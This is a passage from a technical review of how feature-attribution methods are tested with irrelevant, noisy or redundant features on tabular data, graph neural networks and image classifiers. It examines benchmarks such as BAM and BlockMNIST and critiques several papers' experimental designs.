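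An unstable ranking can still pick out useful molecules. On a harder dataset with several virus strains and no added noise, the researchers trained random forests on only the top 10% of molecules by SHAP value. Forests using molecules chosen with one version of the network had an average AUC of 0.75, compared with 0.71 for the network itself. With another version, the forests averaged 0.71 and the network 0.76. Many molecules probably respond to infection together, in which case it matters little which of them ranks first.

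### A tree that ignores a feature

Decision trees make it easier to see whether a model uses a feature. Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data*, generated 24 small datasets with two features, $X_1$ and $X_2$. In half of them the label depended only on $X_1$. The researchers varied the correlation between the features and flipped 0%, 25% or 50% of the labels at random. Some of the importances that the trained models themselves assigned to $X_2$ were:

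| Labels flipped | Correlation of $X_1$ and $X_2$ | Importance of $X_2$ in a single tree | Importance of $X_2$ in a random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| 0% | 0.9 | 0.00 | 0.39 |
| 25% | 0 | 0.00 | 0.23 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| 50% | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

In the first row, the single tree and the random forest were both 100% accurate, but only the tree ignored $X_2$. The forest may have used $X_2$ without overfitting, because random forests usually consider a random selection of features at each split, and with two features that selection may contain only $X_2$. When half the labels were flipped, the labels were random, and even the single tree used $X_2$.

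Ayad and colleagues compared six explanation methods on the single trees. LIME and a similar surrogate method gave $X_1$ and $X_2$ comparable scores, even in the datasets where only $X_1$ mattered. The researchers therefore advise against using either method on data with irrelevant variables. For the trees in the first three rows, any nonzero score for $X_2$ is an error of the explanation method.

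However, LIME's sampling error seems too small to explain comparable scores. Suppose a tree outputs 1 when $X_1$ is above its median and 0 otherwise. LIME divides the values of $X_1$ into four bins. For an input above the median, the tree's output is always 1 in the input's own bin and averages 1/3 over the other three, so $X_1$ gets a weight of about 0.67. With 5,000 copies, $X_2$, which this tree doesn't use, would typically get a weight of about 0.01 by chance. Trees that did use $X_2$, such as those trained on coin tosses, may account for part of the result.

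The answer key also mixes two standards. It gives $X_2$ an importance equal to its correlation with $X_1$, so a feature with a correlation of 0.9 should score 0.9 even when the tree ignores it. SHAP would therefore lose points for correctly giving that feature zero. Only the datasets with uncorrelated features work as noise tests. None of the six methods matched the answer key perfectly on average.

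*Rule of Thumb* (2026) made an existing feature irrelevant instead of adding a noise feature. It transformed a diabetes dataset so that age was no longer correlated with the disease. SHAP and LIME still gave age some importance, while the paper's own method gave it almost none. The paper argues that SHAP and LIME would mislead a scientist looking for causes of diabetes. But their scores may still be right about the model, which could rely on age because it is a suppressor variable or because of chance patterns in the training data.

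### Copies of a real feature

Adding a copy of a real feature, like adding noise, gives the model no new information about the label. But the copy can replace the original. If the lender lost the income column, a second column with incomes from tax returns would do almost as well, while a column of random numbers would not help.

*MCIR* describes the relationship with a formula. Let $X_1$ be the original feature, $Z$ independent noise with the same variance, and $\alpha$ a number from 0 to 1:

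$$X_2 = \alpha X_1 + \sqrt{1-\alpha^2}\,Z$$

At $\alpha = 0$, the new feature $X_2$ is pure noise, and at $\alpha = 1$ it is an exact copy of $X_1$. Suppose the model's output is $Q = X_1 + 0.5X_3 + \varepsilon$, where $X_1$ and $X_3$ have a variance of 1, the disturbance $\varepsilon$ has a variance of 0.25, and all three are independent. The correlation of $X_2$ with $Q$ is then $0.82\alpha$, which is zero for pure noise and 0.81 at $\alpha = 0.99$, almost as high as the correlation of $X_1$ with $Q$. But once $X_1$ is known, $X_2$ adds no information about $Q$ at any value of $\alpha$. A copy is therefore redundant given $X_1$, while independent noise is irrelevant whether or not $X_1$ is known.

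Redundant features and noise affect models differently. *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* (2026) trained random forests on data with extra features that ranged from perfect combinations of the informative features to pure noise. It then compared LIME's top three features with the features that determined the labels and with those the forest relied on. When the extra features contained little noise, LIME's choices matched the features the forest relied on much better than those that determined the labels, because the forest relied more on the redundant features than on the original ones. Once noise made up about 70% of the mixture, the forest had to use the original features, and the difference in agreement disappeared.

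The main redundancy experiment in *MCIR* simulates a household's electricity use with 4,000 observations. The target is

$$5\,\text{Base} + 2.5\,\text{HVAC} + 1.2\,\text{Fridge} + 1.5\,\text{Base}\times\text{HVAC} - 0.8\,\text{Solar}^2$$

plus a small disturbance, where Base is the base load and HVAC is heating and cooling. The researchers added 5, 10, 20 or 40 near copies of the base load and checked whether the four original features stayed in the same order. They compared three scores for the model as a whole: their own MCIR score, mutual information (how much a feature by itself reveals about the output) and PCIR, an older measure of association. They did not include SHAP or LIME in this comparison.

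Four features form six pairs, so we can convert the reported values of $1-\tau$ into the average number of pairs that changed order:

| Copies added | MCIR | Mutual information | PCIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.4 | 0 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 4 | 3 |
| 20 | 1.4 | 3.8 | 3 |
| 40 | 1.6 | 4 | 3 |

MCIR kept the order of the features best with ten or more copies, but the sizes of its scores changed about as much as those of mutual information. The result for mutual information is puzzling because it scores each feature separately, so adding columns cannot by itself reorder the original ones. Either the model's output also changed or the estimates were very noisy.

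The ranking of features can change after copies are added without the explanation being wrong. Suppose a retrained linear model spread the base load's coefficient of 5 evenly over the original and 40 copies. Each would get about 0.12, so the base load would drop from first place to below both HVAC and the fridge. Adding up the scores of the base load and its copies would restore most of the original score, but the reader would need to know which columns were copies.

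MCIR instead scores each feature by what it adds to a few closely related features. If $U$ is the information that only this feature adds about the output, and $H$ is the information in the related features, the score is

$$\frac{2U}{2U + H}$$

A copy gets zero when the original is among its related features, because then $U = 0$, but the original also gets zero if an exact copy is among its own related features. The data don't show which column is the original, so both columns could score zero even when the model depends entirely on base load.

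In another experiment on the simulated household, the researchers compared MCIR with Shapley effects, which divide the explained variance of the output among all the inputs, including correlated ones. MCIR gave 98% of its total score to the four original features and 1% to correlated stand-ins for them, while Shapley effects gave 33% and 66%. Yet when the researchers removed the highest-ranked features first, the model's predictions got worse about equally fast under both rankings.

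## What do the tests on graphs find?

Three papers ran almost the same noise test on graph neural networks, and their results conflict. GNNExplainer, which learns a mask over the features, picked almost no noise features in 2020, but in 2026 it often picked more of them than a random choice would. GraphLIME also picked almost none in 2020, but was only slightly better than random in 2026. Each paper introduced a new explanation method, which ranked first or tied for first in that paper's test.

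### Ten noise features among hundreds of words

The first test used two citation graphs, Cora and PubMed. Cora has 2,708 papers on machine learning, and each of its 1,433 features records whether a particular word occurs in a paper. The network has to sort the papers into seven subjects. PubMed has 19,717 papers, 500 word features and three subjects.

GraphLIME explains a prediction without altering any inputs. It collects the papers within two links of the one in question, along with the network's prediction for each, and looks for features that vary with the predictions. For each feature $k$ it computes a matrix $K^{(k)}$ of how similar each pair of papers is on that feature, and it computes a matrix $L$ of how similar their predictions are. After centering and rescaling the matrices, it minimises

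$$\frac{1}{2}\Big\lVert L - \sum_k \beta_k K^{(k)} \Big\rVert^2 + \rho \sum_k \beta_k, \qquad \beta_k \ge 0$$

The weights $\beta_k$ are the scores, and the penalty $\rho$ sets most of them to zero. Because the scores measure association rather than influence, a feature that the network ignores can get a positive score if it varies with the predictions among the nearby papers.

*GraphLIME* added 10 noise features to every paper in the data, trained two common types of graph network to more than 80% test accuracy, and explained 200 predictions. GraphLIME and GNNExplainer picked almost no noise features. LIME usually picked one to four, about as many as the random explainer. A greedy method, which removes the most influential features until the prediction changes, did slightly better than LIME. The developers of an unofficial Python version of GraphLIME say it reproduces these results.

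The random explainer's result is far above chance. Even 25 features picked at random, the length of the longest explanation in the paper's next experiment, would include on average only 0.17 noise features on Cora and 0.49 on PubMed.

Perhaps the explainers chose only among features that were nonzero for the paper in question, though this is a guess. A typical Cora paper contains about 19 of the 1,433 words. If the noise features were never zero, they would make up 10 of 29 candidates, and a random top 10 would contain about 3.5 of them, which would fit the reported results.

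The answer matters most for GNNExplainer, because if it chose 10 features from all 1,443, we would expect even a random choice to include almost no noise.

The random baseline is also odd in the next experiment, in which the researchers marked 30% of the features as untrustworthy. Simulated users rejected a prediction if any of these features appeared in its random, greedy or GNNExplainer explanation. A random set of 25 features would avoid all the untrustworthy ones less than once in 7,000 tries, so users shown random explanations should have accepted almost nothing. Their F1 score for trustworthy predictions, which combines precision and recall, should therefore have been close to zero. On Cora it was 36%, perhaps because the average also covered untrustworthy predictions.

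In the same setting, LIME scored 89.8% and GNNExplainer 76.5%, the reverse of their order in the noise test. But LIME's lead may be due to the more lenient rule that the users followed for LIME and GraphLIME. Under that rule, they rejected a prediction only if removing the untrustworthy features changed the surrogate model's output.

### Noise modelled on the real words

Duval and Malliaros used the same two graphs but far more noise. Their method, GraphSVX, estimates Shapley values for a node's features and its neighbours together. Like Kernel SHAP, it switches features on and off and fits a regression to the network's outputs. It switches off a feature by substituting the average value, and a neighbour by cutting that node's links.

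The tests added 287 noise features to Cora and 100 to PubMed, so a random top 10 would contain about 1.7 noise features on either graph. Each Cora noise feature had a 0.013 probability of being 1, to resemble the feature for a real word. Each PubMed noise feature had a 0.9 probability of being 0 and was otherwise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In 50 explanations per graph, GraphSVX selected almost no noise features, and generally fewer than GNNExplainer, GraphLIME, LIME and SHAP did.

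The noise features barely affected the networks' accuracy. On Cora, test accuracy stayed at 86% for both networks. On PubMed, it stayed at 85% for the graph attention network (GAT) and fell from 88% to 86% for the graph convolutional network (GCN). This suggests the networks did not rely heavily on the noise, although individual predictions can change while accuracy stays the same.

The researchers write that the share of noise, its distribution and the choice of $k$ all significantly affected the results, though the effect was consistent across methods. They chose a setup with enough noise to separate good explainers from bad ones.

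Duval and Malliaros also found that one variant of GraphSVX made noise features easier to spot. The standard version replaces a feature's value only in the node being explained, whereas the variant replaces it in the surrounding nodes too. Their published command for the noise-feature test uses this variant. If they did not tune the other methods as carefully, GraphSVX had an advantage.

### Did the network ignore the noise nodes?

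In a second test, Duval and Malliaros added noise nodes equal to 20% of the original number of nodes. GraphSVX again picked almost none of them, and GNNExplainer did nearly as well.

They checked the GAT's attention weights to confirm that the noise nodes were not essential to the network. A GAT updates each node with a weighted average of information from its neighbours, and the attention weights are the weights in that average. Noise nodes had an average weight of 0.11, compared with 0.15 for real nodes.

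That difference might have nothing to do with what the network learned. The attention weights around each node add up to 1, so they are smaller on average when a node has more neighbours. On Cora, each of the 541 noise nodes had a 0.003 probability of linking to each of the 2,708 papers, which gives it about 8.1 links. A real paper has about 4.0 links to other papers and 1.6 to noise nodes. GATs usually include the node itself in the average, so the average weights around noise nodes and real nodes would be

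$$\frac{1}{1 + 8.1} = 0.11 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{1 + 4.0 + 1.6} = 0.15$$

These values match the reported figures and would be the same however the network distributed its attention. The match may be a coincidence, because Duval and Malliaros do not explain exactly how they averaged the weights. If they averaged the attention each node received rather than the attention around it, the calculation would be different. Even so, the comparison should at least have corrected for the number of links.

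Attention weights apply to nodes, not features, so they cannot show whether the network used the noise features in the first test. The GCN has no attention weights to check, but its test accuracy on PubMed fell from 88% to 77% after the researchers added noise nodes, so the noise nodes evidently affected its predictions.

### Graphs with several kinds of links

Li and colleagues applied the test to graphs with several kinds of nodes. The ACM graph has 4,025 papers with their authors and subjects, and the MAG graph has 5,000 papers with their authors and fields of study. A rule called a meta-path turns such a graph into a simpler one that contains only papers. One meta-path links two papers if they share an author, and another links them if they share a subject.

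HiSE fits a separate Lasso regression for each meta-path, using the features of nearby papers and the network's predictions for them. It then averages the results, giving more weight to a meta-path if the network makes similar predictions from that meta-path alone. Like GraphLIME, HiSE does not alter any features.

The researchers added 30% noise features, 561 on ACM and 38 on MAG. They trained four kinds of network to at least 85% accuracy and explained 200 papers with the top 10 and top 20 features, repeating this ten times. HiSE picked much less noise than the random explainer in most settings. GraphLIME did slightly better than random, as did ZORRO, which looks for features that preserve the prediction when random values replace all the others. GNNExplainer and two methods built for this type of graph, HGExplainer and HENCE-X, often picked more noise than random. A greedy method that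 picks the features with the largest absolute values did worst.

Li and colleagues also added one or two meta-paths made of random links. HiSE gave these at most 2.2% of the total weight for one network, HAN, and at most 12.1% for another, MAGNN. An equal split would have given them 33% or 50%. HiSE's weights also matched those that HAN uses, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.988. But cosine similarity can stay high even when an explanation wrongly gives weight to noise. If a network's true weights were 0.60, 0.40 and 0 for the noise, an explanation with 0.55, 0.37 and 0.08 would still have a similarity of 0.993.

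### Why the results conflict

| | *GraphLIME* | Duval and Malliaros | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphs | Cora, PubMed | Cora, PubMed | ACM, MAG |
| Noise features | 10, 10 | 287, 100 | 561, 38 |
| Noise in a random top 10 | 0.07, 0.20 | 1.7, 1.7 | 2.3, 2.3 |
| Size of explanation ($k$) | Not stated | Not stated | 10 and 20 |
| Least noise | GraphLIME and GNNExplainer | GraphSVX | HiSE |

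The GNNExplainer results may conflict less than they seem to. GNNExplainer could have been close to random in 2020 too, with so few noise features that nobody would have noticed.

GraphLIME may have suffered from the way Li and colleagues adapted it. It accepts only one kind of link, so they gave it one randomly chosen meta-path, while the network used all of them. On MAG, the meta-path through fields of study links 99.99% of all pairs of papers, so almost the whole dataset counts as nearby. The meta-path through authors gives a paper only about seven direct neighbours. With just those eight papers and 38 noise features, the best-matching noise feature typically has a correlation of about 0.8 with the predictions by chance. Following the links for a second step would add more papers and reduce this problem. Unfamiliarity with GraphLIME is an unlikely cause, since Qiang Huang and Yuan Tian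 co-wrote both papers.

The fixed $k$ may also have worsened GraphLIME's results. Suppose it gave nonzero scores to only five features on ACM, all of them real, and the software filled the other 15 places in the top 20 at random. The explanation would then contain about 3.5 noise features, only slightly fewer than the 4.6 expected by chance. HiSE combines separate regressions for three classes and two meta-paths, so it probably has more nonzero scores to fill the list.

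Another experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that GraphLIME's choices were better than its noise counts. They retrained networks on only the features that each explainer had picked and measured how often the new predictions agreed with the original ones. Averaged over the four networks and both values of $k$, the results were:

| Method | ACM | MAG |
|---|---|---|
| HiSE | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| GraphLIME | 0.77 | 0.78 |
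| ZORRO | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| HENCE-X | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Greedy | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Random | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| HGExplainer | 0.65 | 0.78 |

The greedy method may have done poorly on MAG because the noise features had larger values than the real ones. The method picks the largest values, so such noise would make it do worse than random. The noise was uniform between −1 and 1, and nothing in the setup matched it to the real features.

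ACM may have had a similar problem. Its features record which keywords a paper contains, and the noise was random zeros and ones. If ones were as likely as zeros, each paper would have about 280 noise features set to one, probably far more than its real keywords. Masking a feature that is already zero changes nothing, so a method like GNNExplainer would mostly be comparing noise features with each other. On Cora, by contrast, Duval and Malliaros made their noise as sparse as the real words.

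Li and colleagues instead blame the methods that mask or remove features. They argue that the altered inputs no longer resemble real data, which amplifies the incidental influence of noise. But the network may actually have used the noise, as these methods indicated. The ACM networks had 2,431 features and only 808 training papers, so they could easily have memorised chance patterns. HiSE and GraphLIME could miss such a dependence because they detect only patterns across nearby papers. Redrawing the noise would help to decide between these explanations.

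### Choosing the better of two models

Two of the papers also tested whether counting the noise features in explanations can identify the better of two models. The more accurate model should rely less on noise, so its explanations should contain fewer noise features.

*GraphLIME* again added 10 noise features and trained pairs of networks whose test accuracies differed by more than five percentage points. For each pair, it counted the noise features in 5 to 30 explanations and chose the network with the lower count. Over 200 rounds, the GraphLIME method identified the more accurate network more often than the other methods did, and it improved with more explanations. LIME and GNNExplainer were only slightly better than chance.

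GNNExplainer's result shows why a low noise count can be misleading. It selected almost no noise features in the first test, but an explainer that never selects them gives both networks a count of zero, so the counts cannot show which network is better. To succeed in this test, GraphLIME must have selected some noise features when it explained the worse network.

Li and colleagues widened the accuracy gap between the models, with accuracies of 85% to 100% for the good ones and 65% to 75% for the bad ones. They compared explanations of 20 to 50 features for ten papers at a time. HiSE did best in most settings, while GraphLIME came last, with success rates close to chance and sometimes below it. Li and colleagues suggest that relying on a single meta-path misled GraphLIME.

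The scoring rule may have contributed. A trial succeeded only if the good model had strictly fewer noise features, so a tie counted as a failure. If the counts for both models varied randomly around an average of one, they would tie about 31% of the time, and the success rate would be about 35% instead of 50%. Ties could have lowered GraphLIME's success rate if it returned only a few features per paper. With full lists of 20 features, a random explainer would pick about 46 noise features across the ten papers, and ties would be rare.

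Both versions of the test also assume that the less accurate model relies more on noise. But a model can be inaccurate for other reasons, such as training that stopped early, which may have left it little time to memorise chance patterns. Neither paper measured how much each model's predictions depended on the noise, so an explainer that selected the "wrong" model may have described both models correctly.

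## What do the tests on images find?

Many attribution methods highlight parts of an image that carry no information about the label. But a network trained on such images may still respond to those parts, so a tester has to measure its response before calling the highlights a mistake. BAM (Benchmarking Attribution Methods), the 2019 benchmark that inspired Antwarg and colleagues' test of anomaly detectors, measures this response by pasting objects into photographs and then removing them.

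### Dogs in bamboo forests

Yang and Kim pasted ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, into ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. They scaled each object to between a third and a half of the scene and put it in a random place. They made 100,000 images, 1,000 for each pairing of object and scene. Every kind of object appeared equally often in every kind of scene, so knowing the object doesn't help identify the scene.

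They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene, then tested both on images with one of the two missing:

| Test images | Accuracy of object classifier | Accuracy of scene classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Object in scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on plain grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene without object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

Random guessing would be right 10% of the time. The scene classifier was slightly more accurate and, on most images, more confident without the pasted object. The object therefore helps the classifier less than the part of the scene it covers.

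Yang and Kim also varied how much a dog should matter. They trained ten scene classifiers, with dogs in one kind of scene for the first classifier, two for the second, and so on up to all ten. Bamboo forests always had dogs, so when no other scene had them, a dog was enough to identify a bamboo forest. Removing the dogs lowered the accuracy on bamboo forests by 14 to 21 percentage points when up to six kinds of scene had dogs, and by at most two points when seven or more did. Because the dog's importance fell in one big step, the benchmark separates important features from unimportant ones better than it grades intermediate levels of importance.

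### Three measures that disagree

BAM's measures all start from the average score of the pixels in the object's region. Yang and Kim keep only positive scores and rescale each explanation to run from 0 to 1. Let $\bar g(f)$ be the region's average score over all the images that model $f$ classifies correctly. The model contrast score (MCS) is

$$\mathrm{MCS} = \bar g(f_{\text{object}}) - \bar g(f_{\text{scene}})$$

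and should be large, because the object matters far more to the object classifier. A method that always gives the same explanation gets zero.

The input dependence rate (IDR) uses only the scene classifier. It is the percentage of images in which the region scores lower with the object in it than without it. Random regions give about 50%.

The input independence rate (IIR) works with any model. The researchers adjust the pixels of a dog picture until adding it to a scene barely changes the model's outputs. In one example, adding the dog moved the output vector by a distance of 0.2, compared with the vector's length of 31.9. The IIR is the percentage of images in which adding such a dog changes the average attribution score in the region it covers by less than 10%.

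The image tests add several methods. Gradient × input multiplies each pixel's slope by the pixel's value. SmoothGrad averages the slopes over noisy copies of the image, and guided backpropagation discards negative values as it traces the slopes back through the network. Grad-CAM uses slopes at the network's last convolutional layer, which gives a coarser map. TCAV scores a whole concept, such as "dog", for the model in general, so only the MCS applies to it.

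| Method | MCS | IDR | IIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV | Highest | – | – |
| Grad-CAM | Second | Top two | Top two |
| SmoothGrad | Third | Lower | Lower |
| Input gradients | Low | Top two | Top two |
| Integrated Gradients, gradient × input, guided backpropagation | Below SmoothGrad | Lower | Lower |

Apart from Grad-CAM and input gradients, most methods failed the IIR test on over 80% of the images. They gave the dog's region a much higher score even though the dog had almost no effect on the output. Guided backpropagation traced the dog's edges no matter which scene classifier it was explaining.

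Input gradients can do well on two measures and badly on the third because the IDR ignores the size of a difference. Suppose the region averages 0.30 for the object classifier, 0.28 for the scene classifier, and 0.29 for the scene classifier when the object is removed. The image counts as a success for the IDR, but the MCS is only 0.02. Input gradients would be a poor choice for finding out which of two models relies on dogs, because that requires a high MCS.

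Yang and Kim suspect that Integrated Gradients and gradient × input fail the IIR test because they multiply by the pixel values, which makes anything clearly visible in the picture likely to show up in the explanation. But some of the failures may not be errors. One part of the dog might raise the output for "bedroom" by 3 while another part lowers it by 3. An accurate explanation would give the first part a positive score and the second a negative one. Since Yang and Kim drop negative scores, the dog's average score would rise, and the explanation would fail the test.

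### A digit and a null block

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, used much simpler images. Each image in their BlockMNIST data consists of two square blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which is the label. The other, the null block, always contains a square with two diagonals. A coin toss decides which block goes on top.

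The networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the null block left almost every prediction unchanged. Yet the input gradients of ordinary networks highlighted both blocks. Input gradients highlighted only the digit in networks that had gone through adversarial training, in which the training images include small changes chosen to mislead the network.

Shah and colleagues also counted how many of the highest-scoring pixels lay in the null block. The block takes up half of the image, so a random ranking would put 50% of these pixels there. The share was much larger for ordinary networks than for adversarially trained ones. The same difference appeared with other pairs of digits and with all ten digits. The random starting weights don't explain it, since the slopes after training were at least ten times as large as the slopes before training and unrelated to them.

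The researchers attribute this to what they call feature leakage, in which the input gradients highlight where the digit is in other images as well as where it is in this one. To test the idea, they made a version with the digit always on top, and the input gradients of ordinary networks then highlighted only the digit. These networks had learned to use only the top of the image, so when the researchers moved the digit to the bottom, accuracy fell to about 55%, barely better than guessing.

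Five other methods behaved similarly on ordinary networks: Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation, SmoothGrad, occlusion (which covers one patch at a time) and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the network layer by layer. All five highlighted the null block when the digit could be in either place. When the digit was always on top, they highlighted only the digit, except that LRP still highlighted the null block for one type of network.

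### Why the slopes spread

Shah and colleagues prove that leakage can occur in a simplified version of the problem. In the simplest case, each input is a list of ten numbers. One of the first five equals the label, which is 1 or −1, and the other nine are zero, so the last five never contain the signal. The network has one hidden layer of unlimited width.

1. If training such a network settles down, earlier mathematical work shows that it ends at a classifier with the widest possible margin between the two classes, given a limit on the size of the weights.

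2. One classifier with the widest margin adds up the first five numbers. If $S = x_1 + \dots + x_5$, its output is proportional to

$$\max(S + 1,\, 0) - \max(1 - S,\, 0)$$

which equals $2S$ for any $S$ between −1 and 1. Roughly speaking, adding the positions together makes good use of limited weights because a hidden unit that looks at all five helps with every input. A unit that looks at one position would help with only a fifth of them.

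3. The sum treats the first five positions alike. The slope is therefore the same at all five, wherever the signal happens to be, and zero at the other five.

If the third number is 1, for example, the first number gets the same score as the third, even though the first is zero. The theorem proves this for at least one classifier with the widest margin, but not for all of them. When the researchers trained networks with 10,000 hidden units on this data, the slopes were equal at all five positions.

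The same example shows why adversarial training might help. Suppose an attacker can change every number by up to 0.35, the limit that Shah and colleagues used. Lowering the first five numbers by 0.35 each changes $S$ from 1 to −0.75, so the summing network gets the label wrong. A network with a separate detector for each position can resist the attack. Let its output be

$$\sum_{i=1}^{5} \big[\max(3x_i - 1,\, 0) - \max(-3x_i - 1,\, 0)\big]$$

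After the attack, the third number is 0.65 and contributes 0.95, while the other four are −0.35 and subtract 0.05 each. The total is 0.75, which still has the right sign. On the original input, only the third number has a nonzero slope. Shah and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that adversarial training leads to a network of this kind. Their adversarially trained networks did highlight the right position.

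They found a similar contrast on photographs, where nobody knows the correct explanation. They kept only the 20% of pixels with the largest slopes, or only the 20% with the smallest, and retrained a network on each set. For one ordinary network, DenseNet121, accuracy was about five percentage points lower with the largest-slope pixels than with the smallest-slope pixels. After adversarial training, accuracy was about 15 points higher with the largest-slope pixels. This test assumes that the retrained networks use the same features as the original one.

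### A pixel position is not an ignored feature

The random column in the loan table is random for every borrower, so the lender's model can ignore it completely. But in BlockMNIST, the digit is in the top half of the image half the time. A network that ignored the top half would have to guess on those images, and its accuracy could not exceed about 75%. The dummy property, which requires a score of zero for features that the model ignores, therefore does not apply to the null block. It also does not apply to BAM's randomly placed objects or to the small pictures that Shi and colleagues paste at random positions.

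The version with the digit always on top is the closest match to an added noise feature, because the null block in the bottom half never matters. Most methods pass that test, but it is easier than adding random columns, because the null block always looks the same and the network has no chance patterns to memorise.

Shah and colleagues accept that the leaked slopes make sense in hindsight, because the prediction would change if the null block turned into a digit. They worry that someone who sees a highlighted square will take it as a reason for the prediction. That is a fair objection to showing people raw slopes as explanations, but it doesn't mean the slopes are wrong.

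### Is the network using the null block?

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density*, put a number on leakage. (This is a different Yang from the one who created BAM.) They apply Integrated Gradients to BlockMNIST and measure the size of the scores in the null block:

$$\text{leakage} = \text{average over images of } \sqrt{\sum_{i \in \text{null block}} \phi_i^2}$$

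| Training | Leakage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.657 | 99.12% |
| Adversarial, one-step attacks | 3.324 | 99.02% |
| Adversarial, attacks in many small steps | 2.313 | 98.97% |
| Penalty proposed in the paper | 2.259 | 93.05% |

By this measure, the stronger form of adversarial training cut leakage by 37%, much less than the clean pictures from 2021 suggest. The penalty reduced leakage by about as much but lowered accuracy by six percentage points.

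The measure doesn't compare the null block with the digit. Halving all of a network's outputs would halve its leakage without changing its predictions, so some of the improvement might come from smaller outputs. Measuring the share of total attribution that falls on the digit would avoid this problem.

Two years later, the same lead author tried to repair the network directly in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026). The method finds the layer that seems most responsible for the leakage and adjusts its weights so that an image with the null block produces the same internal activity as a cleaned version. With a single cleaned image, this lowered leakage from 3.597 to 2.417 and barely changed accuracy (99.17% before and 99.03% after). Ordinary fine-tuning on 20 cleaned images lowered leakage only to 2.929.

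The 2026 paper describes leakage as the network relying on the null block, while Shah and colleagues found that blanking out the null block changed almost no predictions. These findings can both be right, though they seem to conflict, because the output can change without changing the prediction. For example, if the digit adds 12 to the output for "1" and the null block adds 1, blanking out the null block lowers the output from 13 to 12, and the answer is still "1".

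The occlusion results suggest that something like this happened. Occlusion gives a patch a score of exactly zero if covering it doesn't change the output. It highlighted parts of the null block, so covering them must have changed the output at least a little. It's hard to tell how much from a picture, because small scores can look bright if the others are small too. Reporting the average change in output alongside the unchanged predictions would show how large the effect was.

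### Watermarks and bright pixels

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) argue that attributions on images mostly reflect what stands out in the picture, regardless of what the network has learned. They trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs in three settings. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it helped predict the label. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it was irrelevant to the label. In the third, no training image had it.

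The first group of networks used the watermark. Their average AUC-ROC was 0.92 on test images with the same pattern but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. The second group scored about 0.89 on every kind of test image. A good attribution method should therefore give the watermark more weight in the first group.

The researchers tested Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP (a version of SHAP that uses slopes), two versions of LRP, and deconvolution, an early relative of guided backpropagation. For each image, they divided the average score in the watermark's area by the average over the whole image. This ratio was about 2 with the watermark and about 1 without it in all three settings. Whether the image had a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, while whether the network had trained with a useful or a useless watermark explained only 2% to 3%.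 A simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network, gave similar results.

This is another form of BAM's model contrast test, and the methods do poorly on it. But the high scores in the second group may not be errors, because a network may need to detect the watermark in order to see the cat behind it. The watermark would then be a suppressor variable. The researchers also took the absolute value of every score. Signed scores might have separated the two groups better, since the watermark should push the output toward "dog" in the first group and have no consistent direction in the second.

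The researchers got a result that is harder to explain away when they reversed the color coding, so that 0 meant the brightest value and 1 the darkest, and trained new networks. The pictures contained the same information, and the networks were about as accurate as before. But with Gradient SHAP and one version of LRP, the watermark's area now scored lower when the watermark was present than when it was absent. Integrated Gradients showed the same reversal in the first two settings.

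An all-zero baseline would explain this for Integrated Gradients. A bright pixel with a value of 0.9 gets a score of 0.9 times its average slope. In the reversed coding, zero stands for white, so the same pixel is close to the baseline, at 0.1. With a slope of the same size, its score is nine times smaller. A tester who uses only one coding could easily mistake this effect for a property of the model.

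Multiplying the slopes by the pixel values can also make a method look good. *Null importance* (2026) compares five methods on ordinary handwritten digits and finds that this multiplication removes much of the speckle from the background. But the background is black, so its pixel values are zero and the product is zero whatever the slope. BAM's dogs and Clark and colleagues' watermarks are bright, so the multiplication makes them stand out more.

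### Newer networks and weaker answer keys

BAM, the watermark study, and Shah and colleagues' original BlockMNIST experiments used convolutional networks or simpler ones. Many current image models are vision transformers, which divide the picture into patches and let each patch use information from all the others, so the rankings may not hold for them. Clark and colleagues suggest that future studies compare architectures.

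Some 2026 work tests attribution methods on transformers, but with a different kind of ground truth. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) applies 13 methods to eight pretrained convolutional networks and transformers, using the same 1,000 photographs for each. One criterion is how well the explanation picks out the labelled object. *DAVE* (2026), which proposes a method for transformers, measures the share of attribution inside a box around the object. If the box covers 30% of the picture, an explanation that scores every pixel equally gets 0.3.

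These scores treat attribution outside the object as a mistake, although nobody has shown that the network ignores the background. A network might recognise a boat partly by the water around it, and an accurate explanation would score lower for showing that. In BAM, by contrast, the researchers removed the scene and checked that the object classifier did just as well without it.

*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) describes a stricter test, DiFull, which separates the parts of the input that could have influenced an output from those that could not. If a method gives a score to a part that could not have influenced the output, the method has made an error, just as it has when it gives a score to an ignored column in a fixed-model test on a table.

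## Does it matter which distribution the noise is drawn from?

The values in a noise column can affect attributions. Clark and colleagues saw a similar effect when they reversed the color coding of their pictures, which changed the attributions although the pictures contained the same information. If a fixed model doesn't use the noise column, many methods give the column an attribution of exactly zero whatever its values are. But most published tests retrain the model, so the distribution affects both how much the model learns from the noise and how the attribution method turns that into a score.

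### Unusual noise and unfamiliar noise

Noise "from another distribution" can mean two things. A tester may add shifted noise before training, so the model can learn to ignore it, or may train the model with one kind of noise and then explain its predictions on inputs that contain another kind.

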